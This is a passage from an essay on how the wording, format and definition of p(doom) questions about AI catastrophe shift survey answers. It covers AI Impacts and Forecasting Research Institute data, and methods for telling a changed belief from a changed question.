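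One person's figure rarely changes by anything like the gap between Hinton's and LeCun's, so a number precise enough to tell the two men apart may be too rough to show whether Hinton's view changed between 2024 and 2026. Some changes are much larger. *What Are the Odds?* reports, for example, that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from around 20% to over 80%. His odds rose at least sixteenfold, far more than noise of Christiano's size could produce, though a change in what he counted as doom could explain part of the rise.

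## How much wording alone moves the answer

When someone gives a new p(doom) two years after the last one, both the question and the world have usually changed, and we can't tell how much each change affected the answer. Survey researchers can isolate the effect of wording by putting different versions of a question to similar people in the same month. Any difference in the answers then comes from the wording or from chance.

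### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest experiment of this kind on AI catastrophe. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, in October 2023, drew 2,778 participants, and its results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

Each participant received one of three extinction questions at random. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The control version asked about the same outcome but gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The dated version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

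| Version | People | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Dated | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The control version got higher answers even though it describes a narrower event, which can't be more likely than the general one. If people die out because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so that future counts under both versions. A future in which terrorists kill everyone with a virus designed by an AI that did just what they asked counts only under the general version.

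Random assignment should make the groups alike, so each group's answers are our best guess at what the other would have said. On that assumption, the researchers collectively gave part of an event a higher probability than the whole. No individual respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point difference between the two means. The spread of answers in each group implies a standard error of about 1.2 points, so two groups with the same underlying average would differ by at least this much less than once in a hundred surveys. The difference was in the same direction in 2022, when 149 people averaged 15.7% on the general version and 162 averaged 20.5% on the control version, although groups that small could differ by that much by chance.

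Some respondents may have read the control version as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that extinction follows?" A conditional estimate like that can be higher than the general one without any incoherence. The answers don't show how many people read it that way. In either case, a few words about the cause raised the average by a fifth and doubled the median.

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points and left the median at 5%. A gap that small could plausibly be due to chance. People who expect the danger to come this century would also have little reason to change their answer, since the deadline rules out very little of the risk they expect.

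Press reports of the answers changed the question again by leaving out disempowerment, which all three versions had included. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

### The same words a year later

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. On the general version, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. The median had doubled in a little over a year. Within the 2023 survey, the median on the control version was also twice the median on the general version.

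Both doublings make the differences in people's answers look larger than they are. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version gave at least 10%. In 2024, the share across all three versions was 51%. The median can double if about one respondent in twenty moves from 5% to 10%. The mean is steadier here. It rose by 2.1 points over the year, less than the 3.2 points that separated the two wordings in 2023.

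The 2024 mean across all three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone, but wording may still have affected the answers. In 2023 the combined mean was about 16.6%, also close to the general version's 16.2%, because the high answers to the control version and the low answers to the dated one largely cancelled out.

The respondents also changed, because AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. The fourth survey analysed 1,580 respondents, with a 10% response rate. Their estimates differed from each other far more than the average differed from one year to the next. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter at 25% or more.

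### Why a longer description seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). Standard probability theory assigns a probability to an event, however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge descriptions instead. A description brings some evidence and some examples to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its "support", written s. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

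P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

They found that a description usually gains support when it lists what the event includes. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

For example, people give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the total they give to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes when they judge each separately. The list reminds them of possibilities they gave little thought to when they read only the general phrase.

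Suppose an interviewer asks Clara how likely it is that AI leads to disaster. For her, "AI disaster" has a support of 1 and "no AI disaster" has a support of 9, so she says 10%. Another interviewer first asks her to consider AI systems seizing power, terrorists using AI to make a virus, and people slowly losing control of their institutions. Each has a support of 0.6, for a total of 1.8, so her answer becomes 1.8 / 10.8, or about 17%. She learned nothing new about AI between the two interviews. If the second interviewer had instead listed ways for things to go well, raising the support for "no AI disaster" to 13.5, she would have said about 7%.

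Despite the inequality, a part can have more support than the whole. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" brings a story to mind, while "future AI advances" brings up very little, so the narrower event may feel more likely. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had similarly reported in 1983 that people gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

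Another question in the 2023 survey fits the theory well, and almost everyone answered it. AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category received 9% on average, whereas essentially the same researchers averaged 16.6% on the three direct questions.

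The five-way question should, if anything, have produced the higher figure, because respondents had to assume that very capable machines would arrive. But it also listed four alternatives to disaster, and each could draw probability away from the worst outcome. A respondent might coherently give the lower figure by counting permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad". Grace and colleagues emphasise how well the answers agree, since the medians are all 5% or 10%, but the averages differ by a factor of nearly two.

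Even the trend depends on which kind of question is asked. Between 2022 and 2023, the average for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, which suggests that researchers had become much less worried. The average for the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, which suggests that their views had hardly changed.

Paul Christiano reached his 46% probability of an irreversibly ruined future by adding the probabilities of several routes to it. Support theory suggests that such a total will often be higher than a single overall estimate, though his posts don't show whether his was. Dividing one route into steps that must all happen, as Joseph Carlsmith did, may lower the estimate, because each step gives the forecaster another reason for doubt. Someone who adds up routes one year and works through a chain of steps the next may therefore publish a lower figure without having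 changed their beliefs about AI.

### Asking when instead of how likely

Wording also affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and any p(doom) with a deadline depends on those forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability that machines could outperform humans at every task by certain years. They asked the other half for the year in which that probability would reach certain levels, such as 50%. Respondents put the 50% point 34 years away when the question gave them years, and 17 years away when it gave them probabilities.

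Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a still larger difference. The combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and the same chance on every occupation being automated by 2116. The two events sound nearly identical, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. The questions came with different instructions and lead-ins, so the choice of noun may not explain the whole gap.

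Suppose someone who fears AI only once it can outperform people is asked for her p(doom) by 2050. If the interviewer has just asked her when machines will be able to do every task, she may have a date in the 2040s in mind and include most of the danger in her estimate. If he has been asking about the last jobs to disappear, she may have a date after 2050 in mind and leave most of the danger out. Her answer could change even if her view of how dangerous such machines would be stayed the same.

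### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict major risks, found a far larger effect when it changed how people wrote down their answers. In a public survey, it asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and they gave extinction caused by AI a 2% chance.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read examples of low-probability events and then gave their answers as "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Estimates for AI fell by a similar factor.

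The choice between percentages and odds changed which group looked least worried. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, had put extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts had put it at 6%. The graduates' estimate was close to the experts' when they used percentages, but far below the superforecasters' when they used odds.

The institute changed two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from the odds format and how much from the examples. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, while the "1 in X" format makes it easy to give a much smaller number. The list of rare accidents could also suggest what size of number to give. Many of the graduates had probably never considered the question before, so neither answer would reflect a belief they already held.

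The format probably matters much less for someone with a high p(doom), because 20% is easy to turn into 1 in 5. It is most likely to distort the records of people who think the danger is tiny. A sceptic who says "maybe 1%" on a podcast and "one in a million" in an essay has divided the figure by ten thousand, but may only have switched from speaking loosely to writing in odds.

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could apply to AI researchers to some degree, though they expect expertise and mathematical training to limit it. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which is some reason to doubt that more practice with rare events would lower their estimates to one in millions.

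### The same sceptics at 0.12% and 30%

The effects described so far come from questions whose answers should have been close, or should have differed in the other direction. Other changes to a question ought to move the answer a long way. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them about more than one outcome and time period. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

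The concerned group, all experts in the subject, gave a median probability of 20% to AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

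| Question | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200 on the narrower question and about 1.6 on the wider one. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' concern about the next thousand years as one of the project's thought-provoking conclusions.

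The sceptics' two answers are compatible, but the longer period alone doesn't explain the difference if they thought the yearly risk was constant. A 0.12% risk by 2100 would then become about 1.5% over a thousand years. The rest of the increase must come from the less severe harms that the second question included, or from a belief that AI will become more dangerous after 2100. The institute changed the outcome and the period together, so we can't tell from these two medians how much each change contributed.

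These sceptics gave answers as far apart as 0.1% and 30% within a single project. If one of them gave a newspaper the first figure this year and the second next year, readers would assume that person had completely changed their mind.

Superforecasters can look more or less worried than AI experts depending on the event they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel between May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The surveys were four years apart and the participants were not all the same, but anyone who calls both events "AI catastrophe" could easily report that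 superforecasters had become more worried than experts.

### From groups to one person

These experiments show that wording can shift answers further than a year of events does, but they don't provide a correction for any one person's record. The 3.2-point gap between the general and control versions is an average over hundreds of people. The control wording may have raised everyone's answer by about 3 points, or it may have raised one in six people's answers by 20 points and left the rest unchanged. Because each person saw only one version, the results are consistent with either.

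Unlike survey respondents, people who are often asked for their p(doom) remember their last answer and may repeat it even when the question changes. Geoffrey Hinton has given 10–20% both for extinction within thirty years and for an AI takeover with no stated date. A change of wording may therefore change such a person's answer less than it should.

Practised forecasters may be less sensitive to wording because they tend to check their answers for consistency, though none of the comparisons above tests this directly. The graduates who moved from 5% to 1 in 15 million had no such practice, so their result is not a good reason to expect shifts that large from a superforecaster or someone who has spent years on a detailed model.

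Comparing one survey with another is harder still. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a version of AI Impacts' general question and averaged 50.5% before the event, about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. But the organisers added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank, and polled people who chose to attend a talk on the subject. They also ran the poll more than two years later. The paper lists all of these as possible reasons for the difference. One person's p(doom) statements often have the same problem, because the wording, format, audience and date all change between interviews.

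### Asking the same people again

Keeping both the question and the people fixed avoids most of these problems. The institute did this in its 2022 tournament, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages. They made forecasts, discussed them with others and could revise them. The organisers rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for accuracy.

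The superforecasters and AI experts exchanged millions of words without converging, and finished with median estimates of 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction. In the 2023 project, neither group moved substantially towards the other, and participants didn't expect the next few years to settle much. They looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. By their own estimates, one of the best questions they found would close the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

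Months of argument seem to change few minds on this subject when the wording stays the same. If someone's p(doom) jumps between two interviews, that is a reason to check whether the question changed, but not a strong one. A stable group median can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people may respond more to new AI systems than to each other's arguments.

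Nobody appears to have published the same people's answers to an identical question about extinction from AI over several years. AI Impacts keeps most of its wording fixed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but surveys different researchers each time. The institute surveys the same expert panel in successive waves. If it repeats its 2026 question about deaths and damage word for word, the results will show how far individual forecasters' answers move when only the date has changed, though for a much smaller disaster than most people mean by doom.

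## How to tell a changed belief from a changed question

To track someone's p(doom) since 2023, we have to rely on what they said at the time, usually in different words to different interviewers, because we can't go back and ask them a standard question. We can still tell from two such statements whether a belief changed, but first we need to establish what each one meant.

### Setting out the two statements

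The first things to check are the speaker's exact words and the question that prompted them. A transcript is the better source for these, because headlines and lists of p(doom) values often drop a condition or swap one outcome for another. It also helps to record when the person spoke, whether they gave their own estimate or commented on somebody else's, and whether they answered with a percentage, odds or a range.

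The next step is to fill in the outcome, cause, horizon, condition and standpoint for each statement. This includes converting phrases such as "the next ten years" into end dates and writing "unknown" where the wording is unclear.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a researcher named Maya has tripled her p(doom). In 2023, a podcast host asked her how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100, and she said 10%. In 2026, a journalist asked her how likely AI systems were to permanently take control from humanity by 2100, whether or not anyone survived, and she said 30%.

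| Element | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 10% | 30% |
| Outcome | Every human dies | People lose control for good, dead or alive |
| Cause | AI, but unknown whether misuse by people counts | AI systems |
| Horizon | By 2100 | By 2100 |
| Condition | None stated | None stated |
| Standpoint | Unknown | Apparently her own view, unadjusted |

We can check whether an unknown detail matters by working out the verdict under each plausible reading. If every reading leads to the same verdict, we don't need the detail. If Maya's belief rose on one reading and stayed the same on another, we can't tell whether it changed, and assuming she meant what most people mean by "doom" would only hide that.

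### When logic settles it

Some pairs of statements prove that a belief changed even though the questions were different. If one event is a special case of another, nobody with consistent beliefs can think the special case more likely. Call the narrower event N and the wider one W. Suppose a person first gives W a probability of a, and later gives N a higher probability, b. Then:

P_new(N) = b > a = P_old(W) ≥ P_old(N)

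P_new(W) ≥ P_new(N) = b > a = P_old(W)

The first line proves that her probability for the narrower event rose by at least b − a, and the second proves the same for the wider event. By the same reasoning, a later, lower figure for a wider event proves that her probability fell for both events.

| Earlier statement | Later statement | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 30% for extinction by 2100 | Belief in both events rose by at least 10 points |
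| 20% for extinction by 2100 | 30% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Nothing |
| 20% for extinction by 2100 | 12% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Belief in both events fell by at least 8 points |
| 20% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 12% for extinction by 2100 | Nothing |

In the second row, the speaker might have given 20% to extinction and 30% to the wider event in both years. Or she might have given the wider event 40% the first time, in which case she has become more optimistic. Maya's record is of the same kind, so the apparent tripling of her estimate doesn't show that her belief changed.

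The same reasoning applies to dates. Doom by 2040 is a special case of doom by 2050, so a move from "20% by 2050" to "30% by 2040" proves that the person's estimate for 2050 has risen. But for many pairs of events, such as AI takeover and the death of most humans, neither is a special case of the other, so their probabilities can differ by any amount without contradiction.

The proof works only if the condition and the standpoint are the same both times. Someone who says 20% overall and later says 30% "if superintelligence arrives" has answered a different question, which should normally get a higher number. But if doom can't happen without superintelligence, a move from a conditional 20% to an unconditional 30% does show that the conditional belief has risen too, because the overall probability of doom can't exceed its probability given superintelligence. No such rule connects an independent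 impression with a figure adjusted for other people's opinions, because the adjustment can go either way and be any size.

The proof also assumes that the speaker is consistent, but vivid wording or day-to-day variation can raise an answer by a few points. A rise from 20% to 22% on a narrower question is therefore weak evidence of a changed belief, though a rise to 50% would be much stronger evidence.

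### Answering both versions at once

When logic alone can't show whether the belief or the question changed, the best evidence is a bridging statement, in which the speaker answers both the old question and the new one on the same occasion. Similarly, when statisticians change the definition of unemployment, they publish figures under both definitions for a while so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for job losses.

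Maya has given two of the four figures that a full comparison would use:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone by 2100 | 10% | ? |
| AI takes control for good by 2100 | ? | 30% |

Either missing figure would show whether she has changed her mind about one of the events. If in 2026 she puts extinction at 12%, her estimate for extinction has hardly changed, and the other 18 points come from the change in question. If an old blog post shows that she put loss of control at 28% in 2023, her estimate for loss of control has hardly changed.

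A bridging statement doesn't show how to convert Maya's answers from other years, because the share of takeovers that she expects to kill everyone may have changed since 2023. Answering both questions together may also make her more careful than she was when she heard only one, because she can see that her probability of extinction mustn't be higher than her probability of takeover, and she may adjust it to fit.

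*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an unusually complete explanation of its writer's rise from 3.38% about a year earlier. Both times, the writer calculated an "inside view" from the same list of claims about AI, then lowered it to account for other considerations, such as superforecasters' much lower estimates. The inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the increase in the final figure came from a change in standpoint, as the writer chose to lower the inside view by much less than before.

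The new adjustment gives superforecasters 60% of the weight and uses their estimate of 0.88% by 2050:

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.4%

Applying the same formula to the earlier inside view gives about 15.5%. If the formula had been used both times, the final figure would have risen by about 2 points instead of 14. The rise would also have been small under the old method, because scaling down the new inside view as heavily as the old one would give about 4%, up from 3.38%.

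The change of method is still a real change of belief, because both final figures were meant to be what the writer thought after considering everything. But it was mainly a change in the writer's trust in other people's judgement, and a reader who saw only 3.38% and 17.42% would probably attribute the difference to the year's news about AI. The superforecasters' 0.88% was also for a different event, an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. This mismatch hardly affects the arithmetic, because the 0.88% contributes only about half a percentage point to the 17.42%, but it means we can't tell from that figure what probability superforecasters would give to doom as the writer understands it.

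### Taking the word away

Speakers often use "doom" in both statements without defining it. Philosophers have a method for arguments that may be about words. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) opens with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man has gone "round" the squirrel. They agree on how the man and the squirrel moved and disagree only about how to use the word.

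In Chalmers's test, the parties ban the disputed word, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and whose truth bears on the original argument. If they find one, the dispute was not purely verbal, and if they can't, it probably was. Chalmers recommends banning obvious synonyms too, which for p(doom) would include "catastrophe" and "x-risk".

Chalmers was writing about disputes between people, but his method can be extended to one person's statements at two dates by treating the earlier and later speaker as the two parties. Suppose a commentator, Tom, says in 2024 that his p(doom) is 15% and in 2026 that it is 40%. Asked in 2026 to explain his estimate without the word "doom", he might give 15% to everyone dying and another 25% to people living on without control. If he also said in 2024 that "there's maybe a one in four chance that we end up as pets",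 then his two statements are consistent and only his definition of doom has changed. If he instead said in 2024 that AI systems would "always need us", then his beliefs about AI have changed.

When both meanings are known, Chalmers suggests giving them subscripts. Tom's doom₁ is extinction and his doom₂ is extinction or permanent disempowerment, so we can ask how likely he thought each was in 2024 and in 2026. Many disputes are partly verbal, and Tom's change may be too. If he now gives doom₁ 20%, then 5 of his 25 points are a change of belief about extinction and the rest come from the wider definition. Chalmers also recognises verbal agreement, in which people use the same sentence to mean different things. Someone who says 20% in both years may have changed both their definition and their beliefs, with the two changes cancelling out.

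Banning the word can also reveal a change of values. Tom may have made the same forecast about AI all along, but started counting a comfortable life without any say in the future as doom because he decided in 2025 that it would be a tragedy. That would be an important change of mind, though not about what AI is likely to do. Chalmers accepts that some arguments over words matter because the words carry a judgement, as "torture" and "terrorism" do, and "doom" is such a word.

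Chalmers stresses that the method is a guide, not a mechanical procedure. Using it across time adds a difficulty that his cases lack, because we can't ask the Tom of 2024 follow-up questions and have only what he left on record.

### Asking people to re-rate the past

Researchers who study organisations and patients have long found that people's standards change between one questionnaire and the next. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in such answers. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains them. In an alpha change, the thing being rated has changed. In a beta change, people use the scale differently, so they now give a 3 to behaviour they used to rate 2. In a gamma change, they understand the thing differently, as when a training course gives managers a new idea of what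 "peer leadership" means.

The original categories concern ratings of conditions, such as how often colleagues share ideas. For a p(doom), the nearest equivalent of alpha change is revising a belief. Gamma change corresponds to counting different things as doom. Beta change would be a change in how someone turns worry into a number, as when a sceptic switches from percentages to odds.

To detect beta change, Bedeian and colleagues had people rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. Someone's ideal shouldn't change just because conditions do, so if the ideal rating moves from 4 to 5, the person is probably using the scale differently. A p(doom) interviewer could borrow this idea by also asking about a risk that is unrelated to AI and has had little news, such as a large asteroid impact. If the speaker's answer for asteroids falls as steeply as their answer for AI, their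 use of the scale has probably changed.

Health researchers call the general problem response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone and afterward rates the same back pain at 3. George Howard and colleagues found a similar problem in education in 1979. People rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, but said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that people had learned to notice their own dogmatism.

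Howard's remedy was the "then-test". After the course, people use their present standards to rate themselves as they are now and as they were before it. The difference between these two ratings estimates the real change, and the difference between the retrospective rating and the one they gave before the course estimates how far their standards have moved.

Maya could take a then-test on the question about losing control, filling in the missing 2023 figure from memory. If she says in 2026 that she would have given it 25% in 2023, her belief would have risen by 5 points, and the other 15 points of the apparent increase would come from the change of question.

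Asking a researcher about her earlier estimate relies on her memory, which may be wrong. According to one theory that Vanier and colleagues describe, people infer their past state from their present one, using an assumption about whether they have changed. A researcher who thinks GPT-4 changed her mind may remember her earlier estimate as lower than it was. Someone who takes pride in having seen the danger early may remember hers as higher. Unlike most patients, both also have a public reputation to protect.

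Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested the method by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions about their quality of life. The patients answered before radiotherapy and again about six weeks later, when they also took a then-test. They were supposed to use the same standards for the then-test as for the other questions that day. But on four of the five mental processes compared, their then-test answers differed from that day's other answers more than the answers from before and after treatment differed from each other. The patients described the same period, and their condition in it, as they had the first time in only 60 of 162 responses.

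That study was small, but its patients had to think back only six weeks, while p(doom) statements are often years apart. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, acknowledges that no valid method yet separates a change of standards from faulty recall. The study therefore ignored differences smaller than a tenth of the scale.

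Other methods depend less on memory. In *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) describe one in which patients rate the same short descriptions of imaginary health states at different times. If the ratings change, the patients' values have changed. A speaker could read the same ten imaginary futures every year and mark the ones that count as doom. Sébille and colleagues also suggest asking people whether the meaning of a term has changed for them. They conclude that no single method is best. For p(doom), a then-test answer is useful when nothing better exists, but any statement made at the time should override it.

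### How far a consistent belief can move

If two figures are answers to the same question, we can ask whether a consistent reasoner would change her estimate in that way. Someone who puts the probability of an event at 20% should give herself at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever putting it at 80%.

To see why, suppose she pictures a hundred equally likely futures, and doom happens in 20 of them. If she expected her estimate to reach 80% at some point in 40 of those futures, she would have to expect doom in 80% of the 40, or 32, which is more than the 20 she counted. Her estimate can reach 80% in at most 25 futures, because 80% of 25 is 20. In general, the chance that an estimate ever rises from a to b is at most a / b.

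Carlsmith applied this rule to AI risk in a 2023 essay. The rule implies that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. He was worried about people who dismissed the danger but would predictably panic when they met a much better AI system. If they could foresee that reaction, they already had reason to worry.

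Large falls are much less surprising. The same person starts with an 80% probability of no doom, so the chance that her p(doom) ever drops to 2% is at most 80 / 98, or about 82%. If AI turns out to be safe, she should expect to end up near zero.

A consistent person can also think her figure will probably rise, as long as the likely rise is small. Carlsmith describes a small risk that depends on something likely but not certain. Suppose she sees an 80% chance that AGI arrives and a 10% chance of doom if it does. Her overall figure is 8%, and she can be 80% sure that it will rise to 10%. In the other 20% of futures it falls to zero, which keeps the average at 8%.

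Steady increases can be reasonable for the same reason. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a complaint against people whose worry about AI rises year after year: if they can see the trend, they should move straight to where it is heading. But someone might start at 10% and think that each year has a one in ten chance of bringing a discovery that removes the danger. If no discovery comes, her figure should rise every year and reach about 17% after five. She has a 59% chance of seeing all five increases, and she has no reason to jump ahead, because the discovery might come next year.

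Some rises in probability are certain to happen. Pruss (2023) retells the philosopher Alan Hájek's puzzle about a cable engineer who will arrive after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with even odds for morning and afternoon. Some time after eight must pass before he comes, which rules out a little of the morning and none of the afternoon, so your probability for the afternoon is sure to go above one half. The a / b limit still holds, though, because you can't be sure that your probability will rise by any particular amount before he arrives.

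#### Too much movement

A person can also change her mind too often without ever making a big jump. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test for this. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her estimate should, on average, be getting closer to 0% or 100%.

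They illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

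Suppose somebody's p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%. Each swing adds 0.04 to her total movement, which reaches 0.16, and she ends as uncertain as she began. A consistent person who starts at 10% has an average total of only 0.09 by the time she learns the answer. The higher total looks erratic, but it doesn't prove that she is inconsistent, because a consistent person's total can exceed the average by chance. By the simplest version of the test, her total would have to reach 1.8 before a consistent person had less than a 5% chance of producing it, which would take 45 swings of this size. Augenblick and Rabin have sharper versions of the test, but nobody's published p(doom) has a history long enough for any of them to matter.

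The test needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, and found about 20% more movement than consistent reasoning would produce. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. A similar study of p(doom) would need many speakers answering fixed questions, and would have to account for noise. Someone who answers 33%, 50% or 66% at random, as Christiano said he might, adds about 0.036 to his total movement, on average, each time he repeats the exercise. After seven repetitions, his total is about equal to the average lifetime movement of a consistent person who starts at 50%, even though he has learned nothing.

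Even a jump from 20% to 80% doesn't prove that someone's estimates are inconsistent. A consistent forecaster at 20% may give herself as much as a 1 in 4 chance of later reaching 80%. We also tend to look up the records of people whose estimates changed dramatically. Among forty consistent forecasters who start at 20%, as many as ten could be expected to reach 80%, and they might do so together because they all read the same news. This calculation assumes that each forecaster had already thought through every argument available to her. People haven't, and someone who finds a flaw in her old reasoning should change her estimate at once, however far it moves. Carlsmith says that anyone who gave 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops". A large jump is a good reason to check whether the question changed, but we can't infer much more from one record by testing for coherence.

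### What to ask instead

Changed beliefs would be easier to identify if people answered better questions. Yudkowsky prefers to ask what minimum policy would be "necessary and sufficient" to prevent extinction, which avoids the word "doom" and may show more about how someone understands the problem. If a person said in 2023 that licensing AI companies would be enough, and in 2026 that only a permanent halt would do, their answers would show that they now think a much stricter policy is needed. A move from 20% to 40% wouldn't show this.

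Critics objected that the wording doesn't specify who would adopt or enforce the policy. Several different policies might each work, in which case none would be both necessary and sufficient, so one critic preferred to ask for a minimal sufficient policy. The more serious problem for anyone tracking a person's views is that the question doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The person who moved from licensing to a halt may now think AI is more dangerous, or she may have lowered the highest risk she would accept from 10% to 1%.

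One defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, arguing that "replace the hinge" is a useful answer and that a probability that the new hinge will work adds little. A critic replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors, and imagined asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. Others tried to clarify the goal by asking what policy would be enough for you to stop treating extinction from AI as civilisation's top priority. But a person's answer would also change if some other danger became more urgent.

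The most direct reply to Yudkowsky was that "What's your P(AI takeover)?" is a reasonable question, and that somebody who talks about takeover all the time ought to be able to give a rough answer. This seems right, because the question specifies the outcome and most of the cause, which p(doom) leaves open, and needs only a date, a condition and a standpoint to be complete. The same critic thought it even more useful to ask how likely a bad outcome is given a particular level of misalignment and set of precautions. These conditional estimates are better for choosing between safety measures, but they are harder to compare over the years because the speaker has to describe the same situation each time.

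A dated list of questions, answered again later with the same wording, would help most in comparing one person's statements over time. The writer whose p(doom) went from 3.38% to 17.42% did roughly this with eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, each of which would be a reason to expect no doom. The separate answers showed which estimates had changed, which the headline figure alone would not. Many stayed the same, but the writer had become less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness and had raised the estimate that people could catch a dangerous AI in time, though only to 30%. The combined estimate for futures that come close to doom but escape it had doubled, from about 7% to 15%.

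The list of questions has to be short enough for people to answer twice. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Two years later he made a far more detailed chart of people's views, which one sympathetic reader thought too complicated to use more than once. Six questions might be a reasonable compromise: the chances of extinction and of AI takeover, each by 2050 and by 2100, the chance of AGI by 2050, and one of the extinction questions again after allowing for other people's opinions. A speaker who dislikes one of the questions can replace it, provided they answer the old version once more alongside the new one.

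## Four records examined

A record shows a revision if the person's statements establish that a belief changed. It doesn't show one if a different question is enough to explain the different figures. If the answer depends on something the person never specified, the record is undecidable.

### Carlsmith: from 5% to over 10%

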